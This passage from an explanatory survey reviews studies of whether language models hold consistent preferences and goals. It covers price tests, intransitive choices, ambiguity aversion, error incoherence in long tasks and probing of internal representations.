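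If an item is worth U dollars to a buyer and costs p, she gains U − p by buying it. Suppose a model estimates that she would pay at most $300 for a flight that costs $220, and at most $500 for a better flight that costs $360. She would gain $80 from the cheaper flight and $140 from the better one, so she would be indifferent if the better flight cost $60 more. If the model instead estimates that the better flight would have to cost $20 less for her to be indifferent, its estimates differ by $80 and imply different choices of flight.

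The researchers asked each of six models 300 questions of these kinds, 15 times each, about flights, apartments and hotels. They then found the dollar values that came closest to reproducing all the average answers. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the typical listed price. The last column gives the number of comparisons, out of 48, in which the model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two ways of asking.

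| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 | 1 |

Chance variation cannot explain these errors in any of the six models. The hypothesis that a single set of dollar values explains a model's choices failed for five models in all nine combinations of topic and user description, and for Qwen in four of the nine. Comparing two offers through an intermediate one and adding up the two steps also gave a different total from comparing them directly, though this rarely reversed a choice.

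The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much she has already spent, which may be false for large sums. That is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, because the percentage errors were small for apartments, which cost the most, and largest for hotels. The models were also estimating a stranger's preferences instead of reporting any of their own. People give inconsistent prices too, as the gamblers in Las Vegas did when they chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is still unclear whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

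### Several orderings in one model

An ordering can predict a model's more common answer for nearly every pair of options even when the model's choices fail a test of consistency. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C in 60 per cent of its replies and C, A, B in the other 40 per cent. It always picks A over B, and it picks A over C and B over C 60 per cent of the time. The single ordering A, B, C correctly predicts the more common answer for every pair, so it scores 100 per cent on the kind of accuracy that *Utility Engineering* reports.

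But if the model had one ordering and made the same kind of random errors for every item, it would pick A over C at least as often as A over B, because C is even further below A. Here it picks A over C 60 per cent of the time instead of 100. The general condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies.

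Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this condition to test seven open models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, the order and the labels. In nearly every case the violations of the condition were larger than a single ordering with random errors would produce, and the answers remained intransitive even within a single wording and order.

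The method behind *Utility Engineering* can account for this because it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with variances of ¼, ¼ and 9. A beats B 92 per cent of the time but beats C only 74 per cent of the time, so a single ordering can violate the condition if C is noisy enough. However, no choice of variances can make the more common answers form a cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

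They propose that a model contains several orderings and draws on one of them each time it answers, so its choices can be circular even though each ordering is consistent. Their statistical model gives each ordering a weight and allows for some random answers. In most cases it predicted held-out answers at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of orderings varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 appeared to use almost five, while Gemma 4 31B appeared to use one, which favoured children and pregnant women over executives and criminals.

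In nine of the 28 fits, however, the method found only one ordering. If a single ordering with random errors also fails the consistency test in those cases, a mixture cannot explain the failure. One possible explanation is errors that affect several comparisons in the same way, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they did not rule out. The orderings also need not represent values. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been confused about Denver, which it ranked as the third-largest of 50 American cities in two of its orderings and as the forty-first in its main one.

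The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The price test found large errors in dollar amounts but opposite choices in at most 6 of 48 comparisons, and the investment test found that changes to the menu mainly affected choices between nearly equal options. A single ranking can therefore predict most of a model's choices when the options are far apart in value and the form of the question stays the same. But the models lack the single set of utilities, with sizes that stay fixed across prompts, that an expected-utility calculation requires. The moral dilemmas also involved models smaller than GPT-4o, and *Utility Engineering* found that cycles became rarer as models grew more capable, so results from those smaller models may exaggerate how often larger ones choose in cycles.

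### Bets with unknown odds

Most of these tests involve sure outcomes or stated probabilities. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also included bets with unknown odds. They first tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied these axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. Most of the later tests used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. When the odds were stated, it came close to maximising expected money.

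The researchers then offered a choice between two bets with the same prize, one with a known 50–50 chance of winning and one with unknown odds, much like Ellsberg's two urns. Qwen3-4B strongly favoured the known odds across a range of stakes, and the researchers describe ambiguity aversion in reasoning models generally as near-complete. People are much more divided, as the French experiment of 1985 showed.

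Qwen3-4B's preference for the known urn may not be copied from descriptions of Ellsberg's experiment in its training text. Many textbooks explain that people prefer the known urn, and a model could learn to repeat that answer without having any attitude to uncertainty. But textbooks also explain that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and that they ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it. If Qwen3-4B were copying descriptions of human behaviour, one would expect it to show these tendencies too. It showed little sign of the first and reversed the second, naming lower prices for selling than for buying.

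The model may instead be using the known odds to break a tie. An agent that treats the unknown mix as equally likely to favour either colour gives both bets the same expected value. It may then always take the known bet for no stronger reason than GPT-4o had for answering A. Its choices would look like complete ambiguity aversion at every stake, because raising the prize leaves the two bets equal. Researchers could distinguish a tie-break from real aversion by lowering the known chance. At 45 per cent, an agent that was only breaking ties would switch to the unknown bet, whereas a maxmin agent that considered every mix possible would keep the known one even at 5 per cent. Bets on unfamiliar devices, described without mentioning urns or balls, would help to test for imitation.

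Changing the model's apparent mood also changed its choices. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel sad, it avoided the bet with unknown odds slightly more often. When the researchers instead added a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activity, it avoided that bet less often, as sad people do. A prompt describing even mild fear made it refuse every gamble with known odds, however favourable. So a user could change its attitudes to risk and ambiguity with a sentence. The newer and larger models in the price study answered no questions about unknown odds, so that study cannot show whether they also avoid such bets.

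### Consistent mistakes and erratic ones

Another way to look for goals is to study how models fail. An agent pursuing the wrong goal should make the same mistake repeatedly, while one pursuing nothing in particular should fail differently each time. Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors accordingly. For a numerical answer, the division is

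average squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have the same average squared error, but variance accounts for none of the first model's error and all of the second's. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance the model's incoherence.

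Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and programming. They measured a model's incoherence as the share of its error that came from variance, and found that it rose the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest. Allowing a model more reasoning reduced its incoherence slightly, but when a model happened to reason unusually long on a question, its answers became much more erratic. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

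That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports, because variance's share of the error can rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.03 and 0.05. The larger model does better on both, but variance makes up 63 per cent of its error, compared with 33 per cent for the small one. Erratic results also do not imply that an agent has no goal. A weak chess player loses in a different way each time and still wants to win every game. A model that always answers A, on the other hand, is consistent but need not be pursuing anything. The findings are good evidence that long tasks make current models less predictable, but weaker evidence about whether they have goals.

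### Looking inside, and predicting what comes next

Researchers can also look for a goal in a model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could recover an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activity while it processed the outcome's description, and that this worked better in larger models. This does not prove that the model uses that utility to choose. Raghu Arghal and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model navigating to a target on a grid. From its internal activity they could recover a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of pursuing a goal than a ranking of hypothetical outcomes, because it connects what the model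 represents with what it does next. But the prompt had given the model its target, so the study does not show that the model has goals of its own.

Even a complete record of an agent's past choices may not show what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assumed that an agent acts on an internal model of its world, and worked out how far an observer can predict its behaviour in an environment where it has not been observed. Often the observer can only predict a range of possible behaviours, because several internal models can fit the same record.

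Suppose a household robot fetches an umbrella whenever the barometer reads low. It may believe that low pressure both moves the needle and brings rain, or that the needle itself brings rain. However long anyone watches, the two beliefs lead to the same behaviour unless someone pushes the needle down by hand in front of the robot.
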